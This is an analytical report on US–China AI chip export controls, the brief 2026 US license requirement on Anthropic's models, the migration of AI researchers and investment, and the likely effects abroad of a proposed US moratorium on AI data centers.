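In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials hoped that selling China this older chip while holding back newer ones would slow its push for chip independence, which critics say export controls have strengthened.

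The formal rule followed on January 15, 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), it required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, imposed a 25% US tariff, and capped Nvidia's shipments to China at half the number it shipped to American customers.

But Beijing had already told companies in early January to pause H200 purchases. About a week later, officials said they would approve purchases only in special cases, such as university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Washington still cleared nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December and May, according to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*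 (2026). As of mid-May, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies.

The Chinese government eased its restrictions slightly that summer. In early July, it told leading AI companies they could apply for H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August.

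Most accounts of Beijing's orders rely on unnamed sources, but Nvidia confirmed in an August filing with American regulators that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 sales (cited in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

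Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. An eight-chip H200 server had cost about $300,000 in mainland China a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, about 7% of the number that Washington had approved by May. The true number could be higher, because the server price includes other parts and a dealer's markup. But the estimate fits reports that several companies received about 10,000 chips each.

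On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Kress, by then interim chief executive, gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, in a scandal that drew Congress's attention to Nvidia's business in China. Nvidia has since reinstated Huang but has not said whether the halt is permanent.

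### Three explanations for Beijing's refusal

Chinese chips may have become good enough to replace Nvidia's. The Chinese government may have been protecting chipmakers that could not yet compete. Or Chinese companies and officials may have expected Washington to block their chip supply again. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation.

| Explanation | What Chinese companies would do | What Beijing would do | If Washington guaranteed future sales |
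|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips are good enough | Buy few Nvidia chips even when free to choose | See little need to restrict purchases | Little would change |
| The government is protecting weaker producers | Keep trying to buy Nvidia chips | Block them where a Chinese chip could win the sale, and make exceptions elsewhere | Beijing would keep its limits until Chinese chips caught up |
| People expect another cutoff | Stockpile Nvidia chips but avoid relying on them | Discourage long-term dependence | Purchases would recover |

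Chinese companies have kept ordering Nvidia chips, which suggests they don't consider domestic ones good enough. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion. The card is weaker than the H200, but US rules allow its export. According to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, customers in China had ordered more than 6 million of the cards, at least twice what Nvidia could make for the whole world in 2027. The price of an H200 server in mainland China had tripled in a year, to about $900,000. Alibaba and ByteDance had also proposed changes to the conditions Washington planned to put on H200 sales, a sign that they wanted the chip.

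China's general shortage of AI chips could explain part of this demand, because a company that is short of chips may buy from Nvidia even if it thinks Huawei's are just as good. Training is a clearer test of preference. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run finished models, but Goel reports that most still train new ones on Nvidia's. Some appear to have broken American rules to do so. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

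The "good enough" explanation is strongest for inference. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's Ascend chips. Global Times reports that vLLM Ascend, open-source software for running models on those chips, now supports a version of V4. But the three companies also wanted the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, so even for that task, Chinese chips are either not good enough or too scarce.

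Developers can usually run an open model on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips once they have adapted it to both, which makes it easier to leave Nvidia and to return. Training on Chinese chips would be stronger evidence of a lasting change, and there are early signs of it. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that DeepSeek is training its next main models on Huawei chips. Alibaba is using its own chips for the next generation of Qwen. Both efforts began under restrictions, so they don't show what the companies would choose if they could buy freely.

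Beijing's decisions closely fit the explanation that it was protecting domestic chipmakers, since it blocked Nvidia mainly where a Chinese company could make the sale. In December 2025, officials considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In July, they allowed some purchases for training but wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. In August, they told companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, which Goel reports was meant to support domestic chipmakers.

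Renting chips abroad has a similar effect. Chinese AI companies can use Nvidia's chips, while Huawei keeps its mainland customers. These rentals probably provide about a fifth of China's compute, though Brookings treats them as marginal. When the United States restricted the rentals in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

Protecting domestic chipmakers this way means giving up a lot of computing power. US export rules credit an H200 with about as much processing power as an H100, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong therefore equal about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026, and 13% of IFP's estimate for the whole of China. Companies are allowed to use H200s in Hong Kong, but the city has little spare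 power or data center space. Officials would have less reason to accept this loss if they believed that Huawei could win customers in open competition.

**Fear of another cutoff** explains officials' behavior better than companies'. Brookings argues that Chinese officials learned from the H20 reversals not to base the country's AI development on the H200. It quotes analyst Paul Triolo, who warns that large purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and renew China's dependence on a supplier that Washington has repeatedly restricted. Officials also worried that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

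A buyer who fears a cutoff has good reason to buy quickly, because chips that have already arrived keep working after the next ban. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the American ban on it, but in January 2026 Beijing tried to stop them from doing the same with H200s. Its concern must have been something that a stockpile doesn't solve, such as developers writing more software for Nvidia's chips or Chinese chipmakers losing orders. In that case, buyers' fear of a cutoff gives Beijing a reason to restrict imports rather than making restrictions unnecessary.

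Companies seem to have been more hopeful. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nvidia* reports that they first showed little interest in Nvidia's weaker chips because they expected Washington to loosen its rules. That may explain some of the early reluctance, since companies that expected better chips had a reason to wait.

The officials' caution now looks justified. Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments eleven months after Trump approved them. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes a bill that would let Congress block licenses for advanced chips, which could make future sales harder. In the Global Times, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua says Chinese companies that planned to use H200s for inference must now change course, and that a long halt could speed up their move to domestic chips.

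Beijing may also have used its restrictions as a bargaining tool, as an investment manager suggested to NDTV Profit in September 2025, during US-Chinese trade talks. Bargaining could explain the timing of particular orders, but the H200 limits continued after Trump met President Xi Jinping in May 2026. The US trade representative said chip controls were not a major topic at that meeting.

Protecting domestic chipmakers best explains the pattern of Beijing's decisions, and fear of supply cutoffs helps explain why officials became willing to accept the drawbacks. Beijing already wanted a domestic chip industry before the American controls, but it still let companies buy from Nvidia.

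### Would Chinese chipmakers survive open competition?

China's chipmakers could keep their customers because Beijing keeps Nvidia out, or because those customers prefer Chinese chips even when they can buy any others. What happened with the H20 and H200 is an example of the first. It provides little evidence of the second, because Chinese companies never got to choose freely. Even without Beijing's restrictions, they could have bought only the older chips Washington allowed, such as the H200, which is at least two generations behind Nvidia's best.

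Letting the H200s into China now would probably do Chinese chipmakers little immediate harm. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal only about an eighth of the AI chips China is likely to buy in 2026. Nvidia has also warned that it may deliver only 5 to 10% of the RTX Pro 5500 cards Chinese companies have ordered. With so much unmet demand, companies could use all the H200s and still buy everything Huawei can make.

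Chinese chipmakers would be hurt once the shortage eased and they had to compete on price and quality. In 2024, Nvidia still had about two-thirds of the Chinese market, even though it had deliberately weakened the H20 chip it sold there. Huawei has grown but is still years behind, so companies that train large models would probably go back to Nvidia. Chinese inference chips would have a better chance of competing, as would the chips that companies such as Alibaba design partly for their own use.

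Protection may last until the local company no longer needs it. Brookings compares Nvidia's situation to that of Visa and Mastercard, which China kept out of its domestic payments market in the early 2000s even though their networks were better than the local one, UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012 and agreed to open the market. But Mastercard got its operating license only in 2020 and processed its first domestic payment in 2024, and Visa is still waiting. By then, Brookings says, UnionPay's service was as good as theirs.

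That example also weakens the case that American controls caused Nvidia's exclusion. Beijing kept out Visa and Mastercard even though no foreign ban had provoked it, so it might eventually have restricted Nvidia anyway. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told AP that China would probably keep pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia could sell there. If so, part of the market that Chinese chipmakers now hold belongs in *N*, which is what would have existed without the restriction.

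It is harder for a protected company to catch up in chips than in payments. UnionPay could build a payment network without export-restricted equipment, but SMIC cannot buy EUV machines. Nvidia also releases better chips every year or two, so China loses more by keeping them out. Beijing has already adjusted its policy for this reason. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, quotes analysts who saw the July approvals as a way to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal. A more severe shortage could force the government to open the market further, which would expose Chinese chipmakers to foreign competition before they were ready.

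### The AI Diffusion Rule

Some American limits have applied to allies and neutral countries as well as rivals. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) explains that the rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, embargoed countries such as China could buy almost none, and all other countries could buy up to a limit. The rule would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

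On May 13, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the limits would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

Critics had warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China for chips. Brookings cites the analyst Timothy B. Lee, who thought this would happen over time as Chinese chips improved. Four months was too short to test the prediction, and China's chipmakers could not meet demand at home, let alone supply those countries. The May announcement also made Chinese chips riskier to buy. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules.

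The rule could have encouraged governments to announce national AI programs, but they had little time to build anything before it ended. Even in the United Arab Emirates, where a large data center takes about 22 months from approval to operation, a site approved the day the rule came out would not have opened until November 2026, a year and a half after the rule ended. Most such sites would also have needed American chips, so their owners would still have depended on Washington. If any open now, the AI boom could also explain them, because it was already leading governments and companies to build.

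The November 2026 package that formally rescinded the rule also imposed license requirements on Malaysia and four other countries, all of which had been in the middle group. About 40 other countries already needed licenses. *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a law firm's summary in The Legal 500, treats the new controls as a sequel to the old ones, although the new controls set no national limits on chips. A Malaysian company that took the May 2025 announcement as a promise of open access would have been proved wrong within 18 months. That experience could encourage companies to look for a second chip supplier more than the original rule did, if a suitable one existed.

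### The license requirement for Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to AI models as well as chips. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released Fable 5 to the public. A related model, Mythos 5, has stronger cybersecurity abilities and was available to selected organizations. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

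The government acted after researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards that might help hackers. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the letter was not public, so most accounts of its scope and purpose came from people with an interest in the dispute.

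The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26, a second letter allowed certain trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30, the department lifted the order's license requirement for both models, including for foreign customers, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

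No country could train a leading AI model or build a large data center in 18 days. A data center approved in response to the letter would normally open in 2028, so any effect on allied governments' own capacity could so far appear only in plans and budgets. These governments also had few ways to replace what they had lost, because none was on a credible path to independent frontier AI.

Customers could respond much faster than governments. Switching to another company's model usually means altering some software and testing the results, which takes far less time and money than replacing chips. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable could have moved to another model within days and moved back in July. Few customers would have invested enough in switching for the interruption alone to keep them away.

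A short cutoff gives customers a reason to keep a second model as a backup. Keeping one ready costs little, so even a small risk of another cutoff could make it worthwhile. But Washington could issue the same kind of order for a backup from OpenAI or Google. Customers who want protection from such orders need a model they can run themselves or one from another country, and the strongest of these are mostly Chinese. A series of short cutoffs could therefore win users for Chinese AI companies without leading any US ally to build its own models.

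Washington has kept the legal approach behind the June letter. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the government had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In November, the government similarly extended controls to rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Foreign companies that depend on American models or data centers now have to consider that Washington could restrict a service they already use, even if no chip crosses a border.

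## Whether researchers and investors move abroad

A restriction could also build lasting capacity abroad if it leads researchers or money to move there, even if few machines do. The best evidence on researchers comes from two older American policies, one limiting work visas and the other research funding.

### Jobs that followed unfilled visas

American companies use the H-1B visa to hire foreign graduates for up to six years. In fiscal year 2004, the yearly cap on new visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000, and two years later Congress added 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. Companies had never used up the higher cap but reached the lower one every year. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2019) combined visa records with confidential government surveys of 2,263 US multinationals to test whether these companies hired abroad instead.

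After the cap on H-1B visas fell in 2004, companies that had relied heavily on the visas increased their staff abroad by 27% more than companies that had not applied for any. The two groups' foreign employment had followed similar paths before the cap fell, and the gap widened over time.

The companies that used the most visas were often technology companies, so the dot-com crash could have affected them differently. Glennon therefore ran a second test. In April 2007 and April 2008, companies filed so many applications within days that the government chose among them by lottery. This made it random which companies went short of workers. Those that lost more applications expanded more abroad, and the difference was still there five years later.

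In a later version of the study, Glennon (2020) estimated that the average multinational hired about 40 people abroad for every 100 visas it was refused, while the most international companies hired about 90. The true numbers may be higher, because the estimate in the earlier draft left out offices in new countries and companies founded after the cap fell.

Canada, India and China gained the most. India and China already had many of the workers these companies wanted. Canada was nearby and let companies bring in workers from elsewhere. Visa-dependent companies were also 6% more likely than others to start research in a country where they had done none.

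These jobs stayed abroad for years, but the cap also stayed in place, so the study can't show whether they would have returned if Congress had raised it. The 0.4 figure also doesn't apply to a freeze on data center construction. Unlike a visa refusal, a freeze would block new machines but not workers, so an engineer in California could still train a model on chips in Malaysia.

### How American stem cell research recovered

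In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into many other kinds of cell. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. They could study newer lines with private or state money, but anyone who also had federal grants needed a separate laboratory for that work. The limits lasted until March 2009.

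*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect of the limits on stem cell funding by counting later papers that cited 16 of the field's founding articles. It did the same for RNA interference, a genetics technique, to estimate what would have happened without the limits. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the limits applied only to stem cells.

American stem cell research averaged 35 to 40% below the expected level. The shortfall was 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, Furman and colleagues could no longer distinguish American output from that of other countries. The recovery started about five years before the limits ended, and before state governments had paid out much money.

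Rich universities and foreign partners made much of the recovery possible. Scientists at the 25 leading American universities had almost caught up within a few years, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterward, while the number with only American authors fell further.

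Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall loss. They counted all 1,847 papers they could identify in the field through 2010, not just those that cited the founding articles. They also classed other countries' stem cell rules as flexible, as in Britain and South Korea, or restrictive, as in Germany and Japan.

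| Where the authors worked | Share of embryonic stem cell papers, 1999–2010 | Share of RNA interference papers, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 25% |

Both studies found that American research lagged in the early 2000s and then recovered. The later study also found that countries with flexible rules gained, but mainly at the expense of restrictive countries other than the United States. Much of the American work moved to US states that funded it. California and Massachusetts produced 42% of the country's papers in the field.

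The foreign advantage was largest in creating new cell lines, the work that the policy targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that in 2002–2005, countries with flexible rules had a 17.8% higher share of this work than of the field as a whole. Over the full period, the difference was 5.2%. These countries' early lead had mostly faded while the American limits were still in force.

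American AI researchers would have fewer ways around a compute restriction than around a loss of federal funding. A university could replace a federal grant with donations, but it could not use donations to build a data center that the law prohibits. Researchers could still work with foreign partners, who could share their computers as well as their ideas. This would keep Americans active in the field while giving foreign teams experience they might otherwise lack.

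### Where AI researchers train and work

China has faced limits on AI chips since October 2022, so it is a more direct test of whether researchers leave a country that is short of compute. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had studied and where they now worked. Its sample covered 10,280 researchers, about 40% of those with papers accepted in 2025. The table gives the results reported in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

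| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 57% | 69% |

Researchers who both studied and worked in China rose from about 26% of the sample (46% × 57%) to about 39% (57% × 69%), which accounts for nearly all of China's gain. Roughly half of the increase came from China training a larger share of the world's leading AI researchers, and the rest came from more of them staying or returning.

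The chip controls can't explain much of the first half, because most people who published in 2025 had entered university before October 2022. They may not explain the second half either. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who stayed in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, to nearly 70%, so it was below 35% in 2019. If the samples are comparable, most of the rise came before the controls, during years when the pandemic also made it hard to leave.

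China's universities have also risen in the rankings. In 2022, the United States had 60% of the top AI institutions, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that Peking University and Tsinghua University now employ the most elite AI researchers.

Few Chinese researchers already established in the United States have left. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up a sample of authors from the 2019 conference and found that 87 of 100 Chinese researchers then at American institutions were still in the country. Recent graduates are more likely to go home. An analysis by The Economist, cited in The Business Times, found that 12% of Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned in 2019 and 28% in 2025.

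Few senior researchers return to China, but the number is growing. Recruiters counted more than 30 leading researchers who moved there from the United States in 12 months, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). They include Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind to lead research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. These researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, but a few of them now run research at China's largest AI companies.

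China has had much less success in attracting foreigners, despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering large research grants. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Chinese graduates who want to work abroad still favor the United States, and their share of AI researchers there rose by four percentage points in the latest period.

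### Does a shortage of compute drive researchers away?

On these figures, a shortage of compute hasn't caused a mass departure of AI talent from China, evidently because other influences were stronger. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, points to China's successful AI companies, pay close to Silicon Valley levels, and American barriers to entry. Some Chinese companies now authorize recruiters to match or exceed a candidate's American salary, according to Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*. The American visa limits probably helped China keep its researchers, much as the earlier H-1B cap brought jobs at US multinationals to China.

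Researchers might have been even more likely to stay if Chinese companies had had all the chips they wanted. Some companies did move people to get around the limits. MiroMind, a Chinese AI company, arranged for some of its researchers to work in Japan and Singapore, where they could use chips they couldn't get at home. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025 and closed its Chinese operations. A person close to Manus told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that the reasons included American scrutiny of its funding and Anthropic's decision to stop serving users in China.

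Beijing then made such moves much harder. Officials said that Manus had harmed the national interest by taking 40 key technical staff and their data abroad, and they reportedly barred two of its leaders from leaving China. They also warned MiroMind, whose founder cut back the movement of staff and data between its Chinese and foreign operations. China's high retention of researchers therefore partly reflects government pressure, and it would be a poor guide to retention in a country that lets researchers leave freely.

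A freeze in the United States would also differ from China's experience because Chinese researchers had no obviously better place to go. Their access to American jobs was worsening along with their access to chips. An American researcher whose employer ran short of compute would have offers from other countries, although few employers there could provide as many chips as American companies already have.

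### Does scarcity make those who stay more inventive?

The opposing argument is that researchers with few chips find cleverer methods. Fudan University, summarizing a 2026 AI report, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7%. The gap in computing power is far larger, so Chinese developers must be getting a lot out of the chips they have.

But this doesn't show that scarcity caused their success, because Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, bought smuggled ones and learned from American research. The earlier finding that Chinese research shifted toward methods that save compute is more relevant. So is the rise in patents among Chinese importers after the 2007 American rule, although those importers' sales fell. Both findings suggest that scarcity changes what people work on.

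The stem cell case also suggests that scarcity by itself does not make scientists more productive. The universities with the least money should have adapted best if it did, but they recovered more slowly than the rich ones, which had found other funding.

For better methods to make up for a ban that halves a country's compute, they would have to need half as much compute for the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban cuts compute from 100 units to 50, and the country's researchers respond with a method that needs 40% less. With 50 units, they can now get results that would have taken about 83 units with the old method, which is still less than the 100 units they would have had without the ban.

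If the country gets its 100 units back when the ban ends and keeps the new method, it can do work that would previously have taken 167 units. That is a lasting gain if nobody would have found the method without the ban. However, AI methods improve so quickly that other teams would probably have found something as good within a few years. If the researchers publish the method, developers in the country that imposed the ban can also use it, on many more chips. Scarcity is therefore more likely to leave the country with people who are good at saving compute than with a permanent advantage from any one method.

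### Who would pay for data centers abroad

Money can cross borders faster than people can, but a few American companies supply most of the money for AI data centers and keep control of the sites they build abroad.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At that price, the $15 billion Alphabet plans to invest in Malaysia would pay for 250 to 300 megawatts. Alphabet might get more capacity than that because it designs many of its own chips.

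The $130 billion in American projects that opponents and officials blocked or delayed in early 2026 gives a rough idea of how much money an American freeze could send abroad. If a tenth of it went abroad, that would be $13 billion, slightly less than Alphabet's one plan for Malaysia. If half did, the $65 billion would buy a little over one gigawatt at the same price per gigawatt. The true share is unknown, and many developers would choose another American state first.

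Most of this spending would not create anything permanent. By Huang's figures, 58 to 70% of the cost goes to Nvidia products, which soon go out of date, so the site's owner has to keep buying new chips. The remaining $15 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt pays for the building, the power supply and other equipment.

State investors in the Gulf could pay for some of those chips. Their governments want industries that will outlast oil, so they may accept lower or later returns than a private lender would. (China's state chip funds are similarly patient, but their job is to build up industry at home.) Even in the Gulf, though, American companies often operate the data centers that local investors fund. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in the United Arab Emirates, which G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate.

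The Emirates would keep more under that arrangement than if Alphabet or Microsoft owned the site, because G42 could look for another tenant if the Americans left. Gulf money could also replace American money, but American technology would be harder to replace. G42 would still need American permission to buy advanced American chips, and no other country could supply enough good ones.

Gulf investors also put a lot of money into the United States. In October 2025, a group including MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor, agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, which has sites in North and South America, for about $40 billion. A freeze on new American construction would push new Gulf money toward other countries. It would also make existing American data centers scarcer and probably more valuable, giving their owners a reason to keep them.

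### When lenders pull back

Many data center developers borrow most of what they spend, so higher interest rates affect them quickly. In an invented example, a data center costs 100 and earns 10 a year after running and replacement costs. The developer puts in 20 and borrows 80.

| Interest rate | Interest paid each year | Left for the developer | Return on the developer's 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.8 | 5.2 | 26% |
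| 9% | 7.2 | 2.8 | 14% |
| 12% | 9.6 | 0.4 | 2% |

The project is very attractive at 6%, but at 12% the developer would do better to leave its money in a bank. Large technology companies are less constrained because they can borrow against their whole business instead of the rent from one site.

Lenders can also reduce lending because they doubt a site's tenants will still be there to pay rent, as they did in Malaysia after the November 2026 rule. Interest rates were not the main problem there.

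Projects that moved because of a freeze elsewhere would be especially vulnerable when money gets tight. A company building in its second-choice country has less reason to continue, and even less if its first choice has reopened. Companies would cancel half-planned sites first. If the owner of a finished site goes bankrupt, another company can take it over, as happened with the Mountain Pass rare earth mine.

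### Which movements outlast their cause

The table lists what could keep each kind of capacity in place after a restriction ends, and who could take it away.

| What moved or grew abroad | What keeps it there | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Only the contract | The customer, the operator or the US government |
| A foreign-owned data center | The building and its power connection | The owner, by not replacing old chips |
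| A foreign company's research office | A trained team that is costly to rebuild | The parent company |
| A local AI company | Its founders, staff, customers and software | Its investors, or stronger competitors |

Rented compute is the easiest capacity to lose, as Chinese companies found in November 2026. Research offices last longer because an employer that closes one loses people who know how to work together. The multinationals that lost the visa lotteries still had larger foreign staffs five years later, but the visa limits were still in place, so this doesn't show whether the staffs would have stayed larger after the limits ended.

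Local companies have the best chance of lasting, because their founders have no foreign employer to recall them. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked on AI at Google and Meta, then helped found Moonshot AI in China. If the United States relaxed its visa rules, Yang would have little reason to give up the company, but a new Chinese graduate might choose to start a career in the United States. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* describes movement between the two countries as selective and increasingly political, not as a simple reversal.

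Lifting a restriction therefore affects new arrivals more than people who have already settled. The 87 Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States after 2019 did so despite years of worsening relations between the two countries. People who build careers in China during the chip controls may be just as slow to leave when the controls end.

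## Forecasts: what a limit on AI computing in the United States would do abroad

No leading AI country has frozen its own frontier development, so nobody has observed what such a freeze does abroad. Forecasts rely on arguments about how companies and governments would respond and models of where data centers make the most money. The most concrete proposal is the moratorium bill in Congress, which goes much further than the freezes in New York and elsewhere.

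### The federal moratorium bill

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version of Senator Bernie Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in June 2026. The bill would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. A summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), defines these as sites that either develop or run AI models at scale, or draw more than 20 megawatts at their peak and use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. If regulators treated replacing old chips as an upgrade, American compute would stop growing at once and then shrink as chips wore out.

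The proposed moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium," according to a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That law would have to meet a long list of conditions, which according to Heffernan include federal approval of AI products before release, a local veto over each site and guaranteed union jobs. Investors would therefore have reason to plan for a freeze of several years, which would make lasting foreign capacity more likely than a one-year pause would.

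*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, says the bill would stop a global race by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. A country that passed such safeguards before Congress did could therefore keep importing American chips even while the moratorium still applied to American sites.

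Support for a national moratorium has grown since the November elections. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats called for one on November 17. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has also called for one, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But both versions of the bill lapse when this Congress ends in January. President Trump, who has urged communities not to shut data centers out, could veto a new bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have about 54 seats.

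### The argument that AI would move

In 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Opponents replied that a pause in some countries would push the work into others, probably those with weaker safety rules. They expected the researchers least worried about safety to join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely, and secret projects inside the pausing countries to rent foreign computers. They also expected governments outside the pause to spend more on AI to get ahead while they could. As the countries outside the pause caught up, opponents argued, the pausing countries would come under pressure to lift the pause early and all at once.

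Earlier experience supports some of these forecasts. Chinese companies rented chips abroad when they could not import them, and American companies hired abroad when they could not get visas for workers. But China's shortage of compute did not cause researchers to leave in large numbers, and researchers in the United States would have even less need to leave because they could work remotely.

Opponents of the Sanders bill focus on China. In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, Lacalle (2026) argues that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it already has. Lacalle sees China as short of advanced chips and the United States as short of power and political support. A moratorium, Lacalle argues, would worsen the American shortage and give Huawei and other Chinese companies time to catch up.

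This argument doesn't require any American data center to move. It also implies that a freeze alone would not solve China's main problem, because closing American building sites doesn't make more chips available to Chinese buyers unless the US government lets them buy what American companies can't use. A freeze would hold American compute still while China's grew, and how soon China caught up would depend on how fast it grew.

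Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 10. Lacalle cites a Chinese ministry's figure that the country's AI computing capacity rose 146% in a year, or about 2.5-fold. At that pace, China would have 25 units after one year of an American freeze and would overtake the United States during the third year. The independent forecast given earlier, adjusted for the new limits on renting chips abroad, implies growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. China would then have 15 units after one year and would not overtake the United States until the fifth. In either case, a one-year freeze would leave the United States with a large lead, but an open-ended freeze might not.

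### Could Washington stop a company from leaving?

A frontier AI company that disliked American rules might try to move its headquarters and operations abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily prevent this. To escape American control, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and the government has power over most of these.

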